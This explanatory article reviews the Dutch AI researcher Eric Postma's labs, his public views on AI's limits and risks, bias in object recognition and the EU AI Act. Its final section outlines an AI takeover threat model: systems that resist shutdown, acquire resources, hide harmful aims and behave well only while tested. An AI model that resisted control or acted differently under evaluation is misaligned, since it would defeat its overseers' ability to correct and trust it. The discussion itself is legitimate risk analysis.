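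According to JADS's *KPN Responsible AI Lab*, the lab's main research question is whether simplification can make deep learning more transparent, robust, fair and sustainable. The researchers plan to turn the answer into guidelines on which simplification methods to use. ICAI's *KPN Responsible AI Lab* describes one project that develops algorithms to convert complex models into transparent, user-friendly forms.

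A common way to simplify a neural network is to remove the connections whose weights are close to zero. The smaller network needs less computing power and therefore less energy, but it is much less obvious whether it is also fairer. Suppose 2% of a company's customers belong to a minority, and simplification cuts the network's accuracy on them from 90% to 60%. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points, so a company that checks only that figure could easily miss the harm. It makes sense for the lab to study these goals together, though they may well conflict.

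ICAI also lists Postma as director of three other labs: Safeguard, MasterMinds and ILUSTRE.

### Energy and water in the Caribbean

ILUSTRE stands for Innovation Lab for Utilities on Sustainable Technology and Renewable Energy. Renato Calzone of JADS and Rigo Selassa of Lanubia Consulting set it up, and Postma directs it with Uzay Kaymak. Postma and Calzone travelled to Curaçao and Bonaire with Geert-Jan Peters to start the project. JADS reported that their main partners were Curaçao's economics ministry and Aqualectra, the island's water and electricity company. Other partners include the University of Curaçao, the Bonaire utility WEB, KPN and the Dutch grid company Alliander. A long-term programme of the Dutch research council, NWO, funds the project.

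Curaçao wants half of its energy to be renewable by 2030. Sun and wind are plentiful there, but they don't follow demand. ICAI's *ILUSTRE Lab* sets out five research projects:

- forecasting the demand for power and the supply of renewable energy
- helping operators make decisions about desalinating, purifying and recycling water
- predicting which equipment needs maintenance
- balancing the grid by advising customers when to use electricity
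- studying how to win social support for AI in critical infrastructure

The doctoral researchers were to spend an extended period at the utility companies at least once a year, testing their algorithms in practice.

In *AI is indispensable for generating efficient renewable energy*, an article JADS produced with the news site Innovation Origins, Postma gave examples of how AI could help. Households could get advice on when to run the washing machine, and Aqualectra could tell companies when there was surplus renewable power so they could run their heaviest machines then. A drone could photograph wind turbines while an algorithm looked for anomalies too small for people to see, so engineers could repair a part before it broke. He also thought methods tested in Curaçao could later help with the overloaded grid in the Netherlands.

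The system that advises households on electricity use has to spread its recommendations, because telling everyone to start the washing machine at noon could create a new peak. People also have to follow the advice. Postma said the researchers needed to listen carefully to the people involved, and that the technology had to be quick and easy to use. He also acknowledged that the algorithms use a lot of power, which the lab hoped to reduce.

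Calzone wanted to add a master's programme and professional training on Curaçao, along with courses for vocational students, so that fewer young people would leave for the Netherlands or America.

A delegation visited the island from 17 to 24 November 2024 to see the infrastructure and find places to apply the research. In *Exploring Sustainable Water Management and Energy Transition In Curaçao*, Güven, Kaymak and colleagues (2026) described the trip as a foundation for the project's next phase. Postma did not co-write the report. By then, each of the five projects had its own doctoral or postdoctoral researcher. The report's summary gives no figures for energy or water saved.

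## What has he said in public about AI's abilities and risks?

Postma has spoken about AI to general audiences since at least 2015, and he usually tries to lower expectations. In September 2015 he was due to give a sold-out lecture in Eindhoven on robots with social skills, which he was working on at the time. According to Studium Generale Eindhoven's *The social robot* (2015), he was "wary of techno-optimism" and did not think the future would look like that year's film *Ex Machina*, which features an android that people can hardly tell from a human being.

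He also agreed to speak in Maastricht on a Monday 15 April, which could be 2019 or 2024. Maastricht University's announcement, *Threats and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence*, called deep learning the field's innovative core and did not mention ChatGPT, so 2019 seems more likely. Postma planned to cover AI's limitations and threats, and to finish with ways it could make the world better.

### The 2020 interview

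In an August 2020 interview with Tilburg University, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, Postma called predictions that robots would rule the world in thirty years "sheer nonsense". He said that AI systems are very good at detecting patterns but "utterly lack understanding of how this planet fits together", and that it takes human beings to figure that out.

He worried more about the climate. Governments were putting extra money into AI after the COVID-19 pandemic, and he hoped most of it would go towards preventing a climate catastrophe.

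He also worried about bias in the systems of large technology companies. For example, he said the object recognition systems of Google, Facebook and others expertly recognise toothbrushes from rich countries but fail altogether on toothbrushes from poor ones. He blamed the training photographs, not the systems themselves.

A network learns whatever helps it predict the label. If nearly every training photo of a toothbrush also shows a white basin and tiles, the network comes to rely on the basin and tiles. It may miss a toothbrush lying on a stone ledge outdoors. The company won't notice if its test photos come from the same kind of bathroom.

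Postma did not name a study, but his example closely matches *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) by DeVries, Misra and colleagues, including Postma's former doctoral student Laurens van der Maaten. The researchers tested commercial systems on photos of household items from around the world and found that the systems did worse on items from poorer households. Some items, such as dish soap, looked different, while others turned up in unexpected places, like a toothbrush outside a bathroom. The systems did not fail altogether on these photos, so Postma overstated the problem somewhat.

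### An authority to certify AI

Postma's remedy was a central national or European authority that certifies AI systems. He told Tilburg University that he had been arguing for one for some time and wanted "democratic and independent checks" on the systems that companies such as Google use. He did not say which systems would need a certificate or what requirements they would have to meet.

Four years later the European Union adopted its AI Act (2024), which goes part of the way. The Act bans a few uses of AI outright and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants. It asks much less of most other systems. Who has to check a system before it goes on the market depends on what kind it is:

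| System | Who has to check it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| App that labels holiday photos | nobody |
| Program that ranks job applicants | its maker |
| AI in a medical scanner | usually an outside testing body |
| Large general-purpose language model | its maker, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |

The Act differs most from Postma's proposal in how it treats the job-ranking program. The program's maker must document it, test it and declare that it meets the rules, but no independent body has to confirm this. Where the Act does require an outside check, one of many approved testing bodies carries it out, rather than a central authority. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to sixteen months for systems like this one.

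The Act would not have prevented the toothbrush problem either. An ordinary photo-labelling app isn't high-risk, so its maker has no duty to check whether the training photos are representative. Makers of high-risk systems do have that duty, but their data only have to suit the places where the system is meant to be used, so a company that sells only in Europe has no reason to collect photos from Burkina Faso.

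For systems that affect many people, Postma has a better argument than those who would let makers check their own systems. A company that trained its system on the wrong photos may well test it on the wrong photos too, and an outside examiner is more likely to notice. The case for letting makers do the checking is practical, since a central authority would need a very large expert staff and its certificates would soon be out of date because companies update their software constantly.

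### ChatGPT and the Dutch parliament

ChatGPT, released by the American company OpenAI in November 2022, is built on a large language model. This is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. After "the planet passed in front of its", it might give "star" a probability of 80% and "sun" 10%. It picks one, adds it to the text and predicts again, until the answer is complete. OpenAI then trained the model further on people's judgements of its answers, so that it would respond to a question instead of continuing the text.

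On 19 April 2023 the Dutch House of Representatives' committee on digital affairs (vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken) held a one-hour public briefing with three speakers. According to the committee's *Masterclass ChatGPT* (2023), Postma was to explain how ChatGPT works and place it in the wider development of AI. Arjan Goudsblom of TechLeap.nl, an organisation that supports start-ups, would discuss business uses, and the Utrecht media scholar José van Dijck education and the media.

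Two months later, Postma described the session in Tilburg University's *‘AI is our core business; our university links people with technology’* (2023). He had kept his explanation intuitive rather than technical. One member of parliament said it was almost like magic. Postma understood that reaction, because researchers do not yet fully understand some aspects of the technology, but he wanted to convey that it isn't magic. He thought that sharing knowledge removes the mystique, and that politicians should be critical of innovations like this.

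In the same interview he called ChatGPT "a PR stunt". He said its makers had released it to make this form of AI better known and more widely applicable, and that researchers, including those in Tilburg, had worked with the underlying technology for years.

He was right about the technology, since OpenAI had described GPT-3, an earlier model of the same kind, in 2020. But "PR stunt" understates what changed when anyone could type in a question and get a usable answer. In Univers' *The impact of a new ‘writing robot’*, a Tilburg researcher reported giving ChatGPT an exam, on which it scored nine out of ten.

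Postma himself treated it as more than a stunt. He compared the development of AI to a tsunami and said it is better to get into the sea and ride the swell than to stand on the beach until the water engulfs you. He meant this for companies, scientists, individuals and society as a whole. The opportunities he mentioned included optimising the energy market and reducing the burden on medical care.

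The advice makes sense for a university department that, by his count, has more than 80 researchers in the field. It is less helpful to a translator whose clients now use a language model, because the translator can follow it and still have less work.

### Why people misjudge AI, according to Postma

Postma also gave a lecture on ChatGPT for Tilburg's alumni. Roelofs (2023), in *Behind the Tech of ChatGPT*, introduced it with Postma's explanation of why so many people worry about AI. Postma believes that misconceptions about what AI can do, now and in the future, often contribute to these concerns. He attributes the misconceptions both to scholars without a technical background, who don't fully understand how AI works, and to technical scholars, who don't fully understand how complicated people and societies are.

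Postma's training in psychology and computing makes him unusually well placed to see both mistakes. Someone making the first might think that a chatbot that writes "I am afraid" must feel fear, when the model has learned from many human sentences about fear. An engineer might make the second by assuming that a program that reads scans better than a doctor will soon replace the doctor, without considering who talks to the patient or who is liable for an error.

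His remedy is education, and European law has moved in that direction. Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen* explains that Article 4 of the AI Act covers "AI literacy". As adopted in 2024, the article required organisations that make or use AI to take steps to ensure their staff know enough about AI.

But explaining why people might be wrong doesn't show that they are. Some of the people who worry most about AI build it for a living, and they often worry about how the systems themselves behave. Refuting them requires answering their technical arguments.

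### Has his view changed?

On 24 September 2024, Postma gave another public talk, to entrepreneurs at the Curaçao House in The Hague, about the history of AI, its latest developments and its ethical issues. CaribMagPlus' *Artificial intelligence will change the Caribbean* (2024) summarised the conclusion, which was that AI offers many opportunities and will spread to many areas in the coming years. The summary is in the reporter's words, and the audience had come to hear about business.

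Two months later, on 27 November, Postma was due to give the keynote at an evening on AI in Eindhoven, as a late replacement for Emile Aarts, Tilburg's former rector. Studium Generale Eindhoven's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the change before the event, so it is evidence that he agreed to speak but can't confirm that he did.

The organisers placed him between Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and Yuval Harari, the Israeli historian who warns that AI could undermine democracy. Postma was also going to discuss fast and slow thinking, a distinction made famous by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Most people recognise a friend's face at once, but need several steps to multiply 23 by 47. A language model that answers immediately resembles the fast kind. That September, OpenAI had released o1, which is closer to the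 slow kind because it was trained to reason at length before it answers.

Postma also appears to have said that AI is here to stay, keeps evolving and will turn education even further upside down. Students in Eindhoven put his name beside this statement in a set of workshop slides, *Introductie tot AI & ChatGPT* (2025), but gave no source.

From 2015 to 2024 he consistently expected AI to be very useful and distrusted both the utopias and the doomsday stories. His emphasis shifted slightly between 2020, when he stressed how little AI understands about the world, and 2023, when he added that people do not fully understand AI. The record does not include his opinion of the systems of 2026, so it is unclear whether he would still say "sheer nonsense".

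### Does AI still lack understanding?

Critics used to call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. Postma's 2020 remark is close to that view. In October 2025 the Dutch science journalist Bennie Mols described how AI had gone from being a parrot to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within three years of ChatGPT's release.

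Contestants at the Olympiad must write full proofs for problems they have not seen before. Stringing likely words together is a poor way to do that, because one false step makes the proof invalid.

A computer can check every step of the proof. Mols describes how someone translates it from ordinary language into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean then verifies whether the proof is right, so an AI that only produced convincing-sounding text would fail.

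Postma said in 2020 that it takes human beings to figure things out. As a general statement about what AI can do, that is no longer true, at least in mathematics. But he was talking about "how this planet fits together", and AI's success in mathematics is only modest evidence that it can work out, say, why a fishery collapsed. A proof follows fixed rules and a computer can check every step, while an ecologist has patchy data and can't rerun the same year.

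His other claim was that AI lacks understanding, which depends on what the word means. If understanding is the ability to explain something, draw new conclusions from it and use it on unfamiliar problems, then a system that wins a gold medal at the Olympiad has a good deal of it, at least in mathematics. If understanding requires a conscious grasp of what the symbols mean, no proof the system produces can settle the matter. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a story about a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following a rulebook, but doesn't know a word of the language. Searle's argument would apply equally to a machine that had solved every open problem in mathematics.

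### Robots ruling the world by 2050

Postma's 2020 prediction covers thirty years, so events have not yet proved it right or wrong, but his reasoning has a gap. He argued that AI will not rule the world because it lacks understanding. A system can defeat people without understanding the planet as they do, however, just as chess programs have beaten world champions.

AI could be dangerous even without robots or malice. Companies train AI systems to pursue goals with less and less supervision. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and impossible to reach once someone has switched the system off, so a capable system could have a reason to resist control. Its makers can't simply read its goals from its weights, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Companies also have a reason to hurry because they compete with each other.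 In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for slower development after a number of incidents, as van Gameren (2026) reported in *Voxprof*.

The first argument for Postma's side is the field's poor record of predicting when advances will come. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. AI also depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs. To take over, an AI system would have to acquire harmful aims, hide them, become capable enough to act on them, gain control of real resources and then defeat every attempt to stop it. If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3%.

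Five coin flips are only an illustration, and nobody knows the real odds. But a 3% chance that people lose control for good is far too high to call nonsense, even though it doesn't justify predicting that this will happen. Postma had good reason to reject confident predictions that robots will rule by a certain year, but his case was much weaker if he meant that the risk isn't worth taking seriously.
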